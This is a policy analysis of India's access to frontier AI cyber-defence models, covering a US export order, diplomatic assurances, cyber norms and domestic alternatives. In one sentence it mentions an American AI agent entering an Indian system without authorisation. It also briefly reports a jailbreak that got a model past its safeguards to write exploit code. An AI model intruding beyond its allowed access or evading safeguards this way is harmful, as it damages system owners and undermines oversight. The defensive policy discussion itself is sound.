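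Several governments already take part. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists NATO, the EU's cyber agency ENISA, the national agencies of France, Germany and Poland, and Ukraine's digital ministry. Nine large British banks received an earlier cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, according to FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks*. Cyber Daily reported that Japan accepted the same model for its banks after its finance minister held talks with OpenAI, and that it continued to seek Mythos.

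India does not appear among these users, though OpenAI may have admitted Indian companies without announcing it. India could follow Japan and apply to both programmes. A second supplier would help if Anthropic refused or had technical trouble, but it would help little if the US government blocked access, because it has authority over both companies.

Money is a smaller obstacle. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for organisations such as water utilities, community banks and local governments. The offer began in the United States, and OpenAI said it would extend it to partner countries within weeks. According to Help Net Security, the sum is credit for OpenAI's products, to be used within about six months. India could ask to join, but a bank that reorganised its security work around the subsidy might face the full price once the credit expired.

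### How much access would protect India

The case for access is weakest for software used worldwide, because Indians get the repairs through ordinary updates. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. The model also found a flaw, since fixed, in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website.

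If CERT-In scanned the same open-source programs as Anthropic, it would probably find many flaws that Anthropic already knew about, and its reports would add to a backlog that maintainers can't clear. By early June, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities to maintainers, who had fixed 97, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). For this kind of software, India would gain more from installing patches faster than from looking for more flaws.

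Access is much more useful for software that exists only in India, because nobody abroad is likely to check it for India. For example, Infosys runs the country's service-tax system and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) runs its passport system, according to Roy and colleagues.

Even here, Indian companies didn't have to wait for Mythos. In May, Infosys and TCS didn't have it and were using Claude Opus 4.7, which any business could buy. Infosys was working on patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software, and TCS was testing its own products. Anthropic says such models can find many vulnerabilities but miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. Anthropic's business customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That was faster than the open-source repairs, mainly because the customers were fixing their own code.

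India needs Mythos to find the flaws that these models miss, and it may not have long to do so. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark came in December 2026. Access gives defenders a head start that shrinks as attackers get similar tools, and CERT-In spent most of that head start waiting. If its experiments stay small for another six months, much of the remaining advantage will be gone.

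It also matters who in India has access. CERT-In can find a flaw in Finacle, but Infosys has to write the patch and each bank has to install it. With direct access, Infosys could look for flaws itself instead of waiting for CERT-In to report them. It has a good case under Anthropic's criteria because it sells Finacle to financial firms around the world. Business Standard's source said in June that some Indian technology companies might have received limited access, but did not name them.

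An agency can still do useful work if it follows each flaw through to its repair. OpenAI reports that Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six vulnerabilities in MikroTik router software. The team tested them on real equipment and worked with the manufacturer on their disclosure. After MikroTik released the fixes, it confirmed that they stopped attacks it had already observed. ENISA found four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and the makers fixed all four. These ten flaws are few compared with Anthropic's thousands, but users can install a patch for every one. CERT-In should also judge its own tests by how many systems end up repaired.

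### What India could ask for

India has obtained access for CERT-In, but officials have not disclosed the terms, and several would matter as much as the access itself.

The most immediate issue is control over data. India could ask the developer to delete whatever CERT-In submits as soon as the model has answered. This arrangement, known as zero data retention, isn't part of Daybreak approval, so a government has to negotiate it separately. Deleting the data reduces the damage if someone later breaks into the developer's servers. But India would have to trust the developer to comply, and the code would still pass through foreign machines.

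Local hosting would deal with the problem more directly. India asked for it in May but had not obtained it by November, when Mythos was still on third-party servers. The closest reported arrangement is at the NSA, where Anthropic's engineers are inside the agency, though the model's servers may not be. Anthropic has a strong reason to refuse, because a thief who copied the model from an Indian facility could use it without any of the company's controls. A compromise would be for an American cloud company to operate a data centre in India. The data would stay in the country, but the American company would still control the machines.

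India could make a more modest request for notice before release. Sitharaman met the banks 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. With a few weeks' warning, CERT-In could have had its advisory ready on the day of the announcement. Anthropic plans to make models of this class generally available once it has strong enough safeguards, and India could ask for the date and the main test results in advance. Some governments already learn about these models early, though India has announced no such arrangement. Anthropic worked with the American government, among others, before expanding Glasswing, and British officials have tested Mythos Preview.

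Early warning of individual flaws is harder to get. The process Anthropic describes includes reporting a flaw to the software's maintainers but has no step for telling governments. Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, and an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit a flaw rather than see it fixed. The developer could tell CERT-In only which product will need an urgent patch and roughly when. That would let banks schedule staff while revealing little that an attacker could use.

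India would also want access guaranteed for a set period. Developers offer little assurance of this, and they can't fully guarantee it because Washington can overrule them, so India would need a commitment from Washington too. OpenAI says that no contract or purchase guarantees access to Daybreak. It gives notice before retiring a model, and has announced that it will remove one of its cyber models from its API on 1 February 2027. None of the arrangements it has announced with other governments mentions a guaranteed period. Until India has such a guarantee, CERT-In should keep its own copy of every finding, with the steps to reproduce it and a test that shows whether the patch works, so that Indian engineers can finish the repairs if India loses access again.

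## The American restriction of June 2026 and what diplomacy can secure

The US government has already overruled Anthropic once on who could use its models. On 9 June 2026, the company released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked many security requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted defenders in Project Glasswing. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either version.

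### The order of 12 June

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

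Commerce cited national security in the order but did not describe its concern. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the jailbreak came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

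Anthropic considers the finding minor. It reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Washington could not have kept from foreigners. It also reports that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, and the order contained no evidence to contradict its account. But Anthropic also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre, agreed that the safeguards were very strong even before Anthropic improved them.

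Customers regained access in stages.

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of vetted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | A set of American organisations |
| 1 July | The general public, worldwide | American organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Some press reports are misleading about these dates and groups. IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model* (2026) described the organisations cleared on 26 June as "certain trusted partners", which could be read to include allied countries, but Anthropic specified that they were American. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* said access would return on a Thursday, but Anthropic restored Fable 5 on Wednesday, 1 July.

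Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had ended the restriction the day before. He wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either version, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised in return to work with the government on standards for future models. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which makes Fable 5 less useful to Indian defenders who don't have Mythos.

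Foreign partners did not regain access to Mythos 5 when the licence requirement ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the American government to expand access to them. For India this matters more than the return of Fable 5, because it means Washington can influence who gets a model even when no formal restriction is in force.

It is also unclear why the order affected Indian agencies. Anthropic had given Indian organisations the older Mythos Preview, according to Hindustan Times' *After Anthropic curbs, US reassures India on tech access*, and the order did not name that model. Anthropic may have been about to move its partners to Mythos 5, or it may have applied the order more widely than its wording required.

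### Doubtful law, effective control

The US Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a licence to export something. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the restriction's legal basis is weak. The Commerce Department cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to people from every country. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies.

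It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet involves an export at all. Under American rules, giving a foreigner inside the United States access to controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if doing so "releases" the technology. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights (its trained parameters). The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

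The government could reply that foreign laboratories can use a model's answers to train a copy, a practice called distillation. But the rules on foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from them. By the same reasoning, providing a model's answers may not count as a controlled release just because they can be used for distillation.

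A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds, but Commerce withdrew the restriction a week later, so a court may never rule on it. Even if the lawsuit succeeded, India would gain little, because Congress could pass a clearer law and Washington doesn't always need an order to restrict access. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI did so, but objected to the practice as a long-term default.

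Hosting Mythos on Indian territory, as India has requested, would mean sending a copy of its weights there. The Harvard essay notes that access to a model's weights probably counts as a release of technology, so Commerce would have much firmer grounds to require a licence for the transfer than for answering Indian questions from an American server.

The June order showed that a developer's consent is not enough to guarantee Indian access. Anthropic had already admitted Indian organisations to its programme and publicly objected to the order, but it still switched the models off. American customers lost access too, which probably gave officials a reason to settle within eighteen days. That pressure may be weaker next time. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to find out which of their users are foreign nationals. If developers can do the same, Washington could cut off foreigners while Americans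 keep their access.

Indian organisations can prepare for this without waiting for diplomats. The firm also advises listing every system that uses such a model, including suppliers' tools that switch to the newest version automatically. A bank could then keep an older model ready as a substitute. A bank that had done this before June would have had a less capable tool for eighteen days, but its systems would have kept working.

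### What Washington has promised India

On 24 June, while the order was still in force, IT secretary S. Krishnan met Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs. Krishnan told reporters afterwards that the Americans had given an assurance that "access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off". Financial Express' *Pax Silica Summit* called this a "massive AI guarantee" in its headline.

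The evidence supports a much weaker conclusion. Hindustan Times reported that Krishnan himself said India would have to wait and see how things worked in practice. Helberg did not repeat the assurance in public. He said the discussions were sensitive and that Washington would continue a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models.

Even taken at face value, the assurance protects only the access India already has. The United States wants to place some restrictions on models before wide distribution, according to Indian government sources in ANI's *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026). Each new model could therefore need a separate decision. Anthropic released Mythos 5 two months after announcing Mythos Preview, so a promise limited to existing access quickly becomes less useful.

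Krishnan also described the assurance more broadly, saying in NDTV's *Taking Measured Approach On Anthropic AI Models, In Talks With India* that access would not be an issue for "trusted partners". But Washington decides who is trusted, and the first group of trusted partners it cleared for Mythos 5, two days after his meeting, included no foreign organisation.

The two governments have said little about their talks since July, so it is unclear whether the talks helped CERT-In get the access reported in November. The assurance has barely been tested, because India had no access to lose for most of that time.

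#### Does Pax Silica cover models?

Krishnan and Helberg met during a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that works to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things needed for AI. India joined on 20 February 2026 and signed a separate statement on AI cooperation with the United States, according to Gulf Today's *India joins US-led Pax Silica coalition* (2026).

Pax Silica aims to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" of AI technology, which could include models. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in March that the group had no licensing requirements. That could mean easy access, but it also meant members had no licence to rely on. In June, Commerce applied its order to nationals of every country, with no exemption for Pax Silica members.

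At the June summit, 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). The text, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, opens with a shared vision and a "desire to pursue" an approach to AI. Such language helps officials start a conversation, but a bank that loses access to a model can't enforce it.

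#### A better assurance

India could ask for a written assurance that names the agencies it covers. The clearance of 26 June shows that Commerce can approve a list of organisations while a restriction continues for everyone else. Commerce could put CERT-In and the NCIIPC on such a list in advance. The assurance should also cover successor models, or at least set a deadline for deciding whether to cover them.

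Washington would find it easier to give advance notice of a restriction than to guarantee access. Anthropic received no notice in June. Even three days' notice would let CERT-In finish its most urgent tests, save the findings and warn the owners of affected systems. American officials might refuse to wait three days if they feared that a model was leaking dangerous capabilities, so the notice period could apply only to agencies that use the model under supervision.

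The two governments could also agree on what would justify a restriction. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily someone could obtain it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first. If Washington adopted a threshold on such a scale, India could at least estimate the risk of another cut-off. But the companies drafting the scale would benefit from a high threshold, and American officials would probably keep the right to ignore it.

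Washington would want something in return. It might demand strict security at Indian facilities or limits on Chinese equipment, since the Carnegie Endowment reports growing American concern about India's dependence on Chinese technology. India has some bargaining power because the United States wants countries to build on American AI. Krishnan can argue that they won't do so if they could suddenly lose access to it.

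### Earlier warning of vulnerabilities

Even with an assurance of access, Indian agencies would still have to find flaws themselves, while the American government will soon know about many that American companies have already found. President Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for a clearinghouse where American agencies handle information about vulnerabilities. Anthropic has promised to take part. The company will also share its reports on attackers with the American government before publishing them, and notify officials of significant jailbreaks.

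India could ask for part of this information. American officials are as unlikely as Anthropic to hand over details of unpatched flaws, but they could tell CERT-In when an urgent patch is coming. They could also share signs of a current attack, such as the internet addresses that attackers use, which is much less risky than sharing details of flaws.

Some of this needs only the developer's agreement. Anthropic already cooperates with at least one foreign government, working with British government testers on its safeguards. CERT-In could ask the company for the reports on attackers at the same time as American agencies receive them, and for notice of any jailbreak that attackers are using against Indian systems.

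### A contact point for AI incidents

India also needs to know whom to call when an AI agent built in America enters an Indian system, as happened in 2026. The first hours are the most difficult because the victim may not know whether it is dealing with a criminal, a spy agency or a failed test, and so whether to call the police, prepare for more attacks or ask a company to stop a program. *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026), an analysis for the American think tank CSIS, calls the Indian and American governments' response an early test of whether they can manage the risks of frontier AI together.

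The United States and China have agreed to build something similar. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping decided at their September summit in Washington to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a wider dialogue on risks and benefits. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". The article's headline compares the channel to a nuclear hotline, but neither statement describes how it would work.

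Neither part of the agreement appears to have produced much by 19 November, when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out plans for the dialogue but did not mention whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported a week later that the talks had yet to take place and that the governments had not disclosed who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists better communication on AI risks among the results of earlier summits but does not report a first session of the dialogue.

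India can therefore copy the idea, but there is no proven design to copy. The two governments would first have to decide what counts as an incident. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* differ widely on this. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests an alert whenever an autonomous agent gets unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

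India would be better off with Triolo's threshold. An agent that reads a few files on a government portal causes little harm, but it may have left behind a way back in, and the portal's owner can't check for one without knowing about the intrusion. Chan's threshold would exclude such a case. To avoid too many trivial alerts, officials could send minor cases to technical staff and call senior officials only about attacks on critical infrastructure.

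American officials can only pass on what they know. Triolo says that both Washington and Beijing would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Without such rules, a developer could discover that its agent had entered an Indian system and tell nobody in government. India should also ask each developer for a direct contact, so that CERT-In doesn't have to rely on Washington to pass on messages.

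The United States and China need a channel mainly to convince each other that an accident is not an attack. India and the United States are less likely to misjudge each other so badly. Washington would send most of the alerts on a channel between them, since most of the relevant developers are American. CERT-In could provide logs from the systems an agent entered, which the developer needs to work out what went wrong.

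CERT-In is the obvious Indian contact for technical matters, and the national cyber security coordinator would take over if a case involved several ministries or a possible foreign attack. CAISI understands the models, but it is a testing centre and may not be able to make a company act at night, so the agreement should name an American office that can.

### What the UN norms ask of a government

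India could also appeal to rules the United States has already accepted. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans and Chinese, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. All UN members endorsed them again in 2021.

Under one norm, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with information technology. Under another, they should respond to reasonable requests for help when malicious activity from their territory affects another country's critical infrastructure. States should also report vulnerabilities responsibly under the norms, which supports India's case for earlier warnings.

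The norm on territory resembles an older legal duty. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in its waters had done to British warships. The court didn't establish who had laid the mines, but it held that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. France and Japan hold that this duty also binds states in cyberspace. Britain has argued that it is not yet an established rule of international law there.

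The duty is harder to apply to a private developer. A government is generally responsible for a company's actions only if it directs or controls them, or later adopts them as its own. An American company that loses control of a test agent is not acting for the American government. The word "wrongful" may also exclude such accidents. International law mainly binds states, so on a narrow reading a company's accident is not an internationally wrongful act and the norm doesn't apply. On a broader reading, the norm covers harm that would be unlawful if a state had caused it.

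The other difficulty is that officials in Washington may know nothing of a test until the developer or the victim tells them. When government experts explained the norms in 2021, they said states were not expected to monitor everything on their territory. But American officials can no longer plead ignorance once India has notified them, so India should send a formal notice as soon as it has reasonable evidence, even if it isn't sure who is responsible. The notice should include the times, addresses and affected systems.

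The June order helps India's argument. The norm expects a government to take reasonable steps within its abilities, and the United States showed that it could halt a developer's newest models worldwide in an evening, so it would struggle to claim that it can't stop one agent. The order doesn't prove that the United States knew about the agent, and a brief intrusion may be too minor to trigger a legal duty, but the order does make US inaction after a notice hard to defend.

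India has not made full use of these rules, partly because its position is unclear. Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds considerable ambiguity in India's cyber doctrine and links India's approach to its relations with rival powers. If India relied on the duty, other countries could cite it against India when criminals attack them from Indian territory. That risk seems acceptable, because India already has laws and police for such cases but has no authority over an American laboratory.

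### Partners with the same problem

The June order treated India like every other foreign country, which gives India potential allies. Kapoor (2026), in *National Security vs AI Access*, reported two days after the order that French President Emmanuel Macron had spoken of India and France exploring deeper cooperation in AI. The two countries have not since announced an agreement on model access or cyber defence.

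India and France could start with work that needs no American permission. They could test the same open-weight models and compare results, or divide up widely used open-source programs so that they don't both scan the same code. Sharing results from closed models would be harder, because the developer's terms may forbid it. France's cyber agency already takes part in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, so it could at least advise India on which terms to negotiate.

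France would also be a useful partner on the UN norms, since it already accepts that the duty over territory is binding. India and France could publish a joint view of what a government should do after learning that a developer's agent has entered foreign systems. A new treaty is a long way off. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

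Washington would find it harder to refuse a joint request on access from Pax Silica members than one from India alone. The members could ask for the same notice period before any future restriction, which would be a small concession for the United States and wouldn't require it to rank its partners. The obstacle is that each member may hope to get a better deal by itself. Japan negotiated with OpenAI for its own banks, and India sought its assurance from Helberg in a bilateral meeting at a summit where the other members were present.

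## Building and hosting models in India

India would be safer from another cut-off like June's if it used models that nobody abroad can switch off. CERT-In already examines code with open-weight and Indian models, and the government supports Indian developers who are training new ones. Mint reported in mid-July that CERT-In had spent six months developing its code-testing platform, so the work began around January, about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The American restriction probably just made the work more urgent, although *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) presents the testing as a response to it.

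### CERT-In's test facility

The facility is a sandbox, an isolated environment where staff can examine software without affecting systems in use. IT secretary S. Krishnan also calls it a "war room". Staff use AI models to look for flaws, then fix any they find or alert the company responsible. CERT-In's director general, Sanjay Bahl, told Mint that the agency had been doing this with leading state-owned financial companies. In May it was also testing Aadhaar and the government's login systems, according to Outlook Business' *Infosys, TCS join India's Mythos AI risk assessment*.

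Some press reports confuse the sandbox with the models inside it. NDTV Profit's *Looking At Sandbox AI Model With 60-70% of Mythos Capabilities* quoted Krishnan as saying India was "looking to set up a sandbox model", although other outlets reported the same day that CERT-In was already using the facility. CERT-In built the sandbox in India, but its capabilities depend on the models inside, which can come from anywhere. Outlook Business later described them as a mix of open-source and domestic models, including Sarvam AI's.

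Krishnan called the exercise a "dry run" for Mythos, according to Business Standard's *Access to Mythos a priority, but India using other AI models too*. Such practice is useful whichever model an agency ends up using, because the agency has to decide which code the model may access, who checks the findings and who tells the software's owner. Aryan reported that the war room should also help India develop its own models and defences without relying heavily on frontier models.

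The other aim was to deal with "a significant proportion of vulnerabilities" before Mythos arrived. Krishnan didn't say how many flaws CERT-In had found or fixed, and nobody knows the total, so the proportion is unknown. A flaw also stays open until the owner of the affected system acts. Bahl told Mint that CERT-In often penalises companies that ignore its notices, which is hard to reconcile with Bharadwaj's description of an agency without enforcement functions. Bahl said compliance was mostly high but didn't give a rate.

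### The Indian models

The government supports 20 models from 12 developers under the IndiaAI Mission, which it approved in March 2024, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). Some are general-purpose language models, and others are smaller models for a single sector. Five of the developers, including Tech Mahindra and Fractal, were still working towards releases over the following 12 to 15 months.

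The models differ widely in size, which developers measure in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. Sarvam 105B, built by the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, has 105 billion. The company says it trained the model from scratch in India with resources from the Mission, according to Mint's *Sarvam to build defence AI for Indian Armed Forces*. Param 2, built by the government-backed non-profit BharatGen, has 17 billion parameters and supports English and all 22 of India's scheduled languages. ZenteiQ's two Dhir models have about 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, judging by their names. Soket AI Labs has released EKA-1.

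A model's size indicates what it costs to run, though it is a poor guide to how well the model finds flaws. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, Param 2 takes up 34 gigabytes of memory and fits on one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. Sarvam 105B takes up 210 gigabytes and needs at least three chips. A large bank could afford to run either model in its own data centre.

Training needs far more computing power. The Mission's budget of ₹10,372 crore is a little over $1 billion, about the same as the credit OpenAI committed to users of its Daybreak programme. The budget also has to cover datasets, skills courses, finance for startups and other work. Spending all of it on the 20 models would have given each an average of about ₹519 crore, so the actual average must be smaller.

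The government has asked Sarvam and BharatGen to refine their existing models to reach cyber capabilities comparable to those of Mythos, according to Angel One's *Indian Government Working with Sarvam and BharatGen for Mythos-like AI Models* (2026), which cites The Economic Times. This usually means training a model further on code with known flaws and connecting it to tools that run a program and show where it fails. Refining a model is much cheaper than training a new one, but a weak original model limits how capable the refined version can be.

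Soket is working in stages. Its founder, Abhishek Upperwal, told Outlook Business that the company would begin by flagging flaws for engineers to investigate and add patch-writing later. He considers testing and exploiting flaws a further layer of capability, and he expects that matching Mythos will take several rounds of development. The first stage alone would help defenders.

The officials and founders quoted in Business Standard and Outlook Business cite no published test of how well any Indian model finds flaws. A bank would need such a test to choose between these models.

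### Do the substitutes reach 60 or 85 per cent of Mythos?

Officials and developers have given percentages instead. In July Krishnan put the models in CERT-In's sandbox at 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capability. After CERT-In obtained Mythos in November, the Hindi news outlet Aaj Tak gave a figure of 80 to 85 per cent. The two figures describe different things, so the higher one does not necessarily show progress.

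| Who made the claim | When | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krishnan, in Business Standard | 13 July | 60–70% | Models CERT-In was using, compared with Mythos |
| Krishnan, in Mint | 13 July | About 60% | The "overall performance" of the same models |
| Aaj Tak, without a named source | November | 80–85% | Other models CERT-In was testing, compared with Mythos |
| An unnamed official, in Business Standard | 9 November | Up to 80% | Some Indian models, compared with leading frontier models |
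| Upperwal, in Outlook Business | December | 60–70% | What Indian models could initially achieve in cybersecurity |

Krishnan was passing on CERT-In's opinion when he said it had models "which they believe" were at 60 to 70 per cent. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* called the same range an estimate, which sounds more like the result of a test. CERT-In could hardly have done a thorough comparison by then, because it had Mythos for at most ten days before the American order of 12 June, and possibly not at all.

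In the Hindi sentence, Aaj Tak's figure refers to the capabilities of the other models, not to CERT-In's own efficiency. Efficiency also depends on staff and procedures, so it could rise without any improvement in the models. CERT-In may have switched to better open-weight models since July, which would make a rise to 80 per cent plausible, but outsiders can't check because Aaj Tak doesn't identify the models.

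None of these claims comes with a defined measure. "65 per cent of Mythos" could mean that a model finds 65 per cent as many flaws as Mythos, or that it scores 65 per cent as high on some test. A model might find 90 of 100 simple flaws but exploit only 10 of them, and a single percentage would not show the difference. The unnamed official's figure may not concern cybersecurity at all.

Now that CERT-In has Mythos, it could test these claims on a few hundred flaws in open-source programs, all disclosed after the models' training data ends so that no model could have memorised the answers. It would run every model on the unpatched versions with the same time and budget, then publish the share of flaws each one found and the number of false alarms it raised.

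### What a 65 per cent model would miss

If the figure does mean the share of flaws found, a domestic model would find 650 of the 1,000 flaws that a foreign model could find in an Indian payment system. Even if the owner fixes all 650, an attacker with the foreign model can still find the other 350. The owner is much better off than with no model, but the attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws, which are probably the subtler ones.

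The weaker domestic model would probably also raise more false alarms. When people checked Mythos Preview's reports on open-source software, about nine in ten described real flaws. If the domestic model were right only half the time and an engineer took four hours to check each report, engineers would spend eight hours checking reports for every real flaw they confirmed, compared with about 4.4 hours at Mythos Preview's rate.

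| | Foreign model | Domestic model |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws found | 1,000 | 650 |
| False alarms | 111 | 650 |
| Hours spent checking | 4,444 | 5,200 |
| Hours per real flaw | 4.4 | 8 |

With the domestic model, engineers spend 17 per cent more time checking reports and end up with 35 per cent fewer flaws to fix.

A second model could close some of the gap if it missed different flaws from the first. If two models each found 65 per cent of the flaws independently, together they would miss about 120 of the 1,000. Real models often learn from similar data and overlook the same flaws, so the gain would be smaller, and engineers would have two sets of false alarms to check. CERT-In is testing several models, which Aaj Tak presents as a way to avoid depending on one.

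### Training, adapting or hosting a model

Discussions of "sovereign AI" often fail to distinguish between training a model from scratch, adapting an open-weight model, and hosting a foreign closed model on Indian servers. These options differ in cost and in what they protect against.

| | Train from scratch | Adapt an open-weight model | Host a foreign closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Highest, and it recurs with each new generation | Servers and some further training | Licence fees and very secure servers |
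| Delay | Probably years to approach Mythos | Weeks or months | Depends on the developer and Washington |
| Capability | Probably the lowest at first | Some months behind the frontier | The best available, if India gets new versions |
| Secrecy of code | Code can stay on the owner's machines | Code can stay on the owner's machines | Code can stay in India, but the developer may want oversight |
| Exposure to withdrawal | Nobody abroad can withdraw the model | Nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy, but the developer may stop publishing new ones | The developer or Washington can end support or withhold updates |

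BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, compares training a model to building a country's first semiconductor factory. The factory gives engineers somewhere to learn, even if they take years to reach the most advanced processes. That chance to learn is the strongest reason to train models in India, because engineers who only use other people's models learn much less about how to build one. But training would not make India fully independent, since the most powerful training chips are American designs and Washington can restrict their export too.

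Adapting an open-weight model is the quickest way to protect code that can't leave the country. CERT-In can start with a model as good as the one many attackers will download, then improve it with examples that attackers don't have. But a foreign developer could have trained the model to overlook certain flaws, which would be very hard to detect. Running models from different developers on the most important code would reduce this risk.

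Only hosting would give India both Mythos's full capability and local control of the code. India would still need a copy from Anthropic and probably an American export licence. Even then, hosting would do more to keep the code secret than to protect India from losing access to the model. If Washington ordered Anthropic to stop serving India, a local copy might keep running for a while, but only if it didn't need the company's permission each time it started. The copy would also fall behind as attackers got newer models.

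For the next year or two, CERT-In will probably need both Mythos and open-weight models. It can add Indian models once they find flaws that the open-weight models miss.

### Should the money go to models or to repairs?

Upperwal cites India's wait for Mythos as an example of the danger of relying on foreign providers. He argues that a provider could withdraw access even after granting it, or delay newer versions, which matters to power plants as much as to IT companies. Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar has also called for stronger domestic AI defences, warning that rogue actors could exploit increasingly powerful systems, according to Free Press Journal's *India Needs Strong AI Defence Capabilities Amid Rising Risks*.

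Both men's companies would benefit from such a policy. The Mission chose Soket as one of its developers. In October, Sarvam signed a five-year agreement with the defence ministry to build and deploy AI applications for the armed forces, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Inks 5-Year Pact With Defence Ministry For AI Projects* (2026). Officials should therefore ask for test results before they accept claims about the models. But the June order showed that the risk of withdrawal is real.

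The government may go further than buying Indian models. An official told Business Standard in November that it could ask critical departments in Delhi and the states to avoid foreign frontier models and agents completely. This would change little for military networks with no internet connection, because they can't use a model on Anthropic's servers anyway. But it could weaken security elsewhere. A department that runs a public portal would have to check it for flaws with a weaker model, while attackers could probe it with any model they could get. A rule based on the sensitivity of the code would protect secrets and still let departments use the best models on less sensitive code.

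CERT-In's April advisory supports the case for spending the money on patching and staff instead. It asks organisations to patch their systems and invest in staff skills, according to Business Standard's *Cert-In warns of Claude Mythos disruptions, issues guidelines for companies*. Bal expects attackers to have an advantage in the near term, partly because many owners have little incentive to patch. He gives the example of an internet-connected refrigerator, whose manufacturer earns its money at the sale and has little reason to issue updates years later. The buyer may not know how to install them, and a better Indian model would not change either problem.

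Whether a better model is worth paying for depends on how many flaws the owner can repair. Suppose the engineers for the payment system with 1,000 flaws can repair 300 a year. At the end of the year, 700 remain whether they use the domestic model, which finds 650, or the foreign one, which finds all 1,000. If the owner doubles the repair team, 400 remain with either model. The foreign model leaves fewer flaws only if the team can repair more than 650 a year, although below that it may help engineers choose the most dangerous flaws to repair first. Indian banks that take one to three months to apply a patch probably repair flaws far too slowly for the foreign model to reduce the number left.

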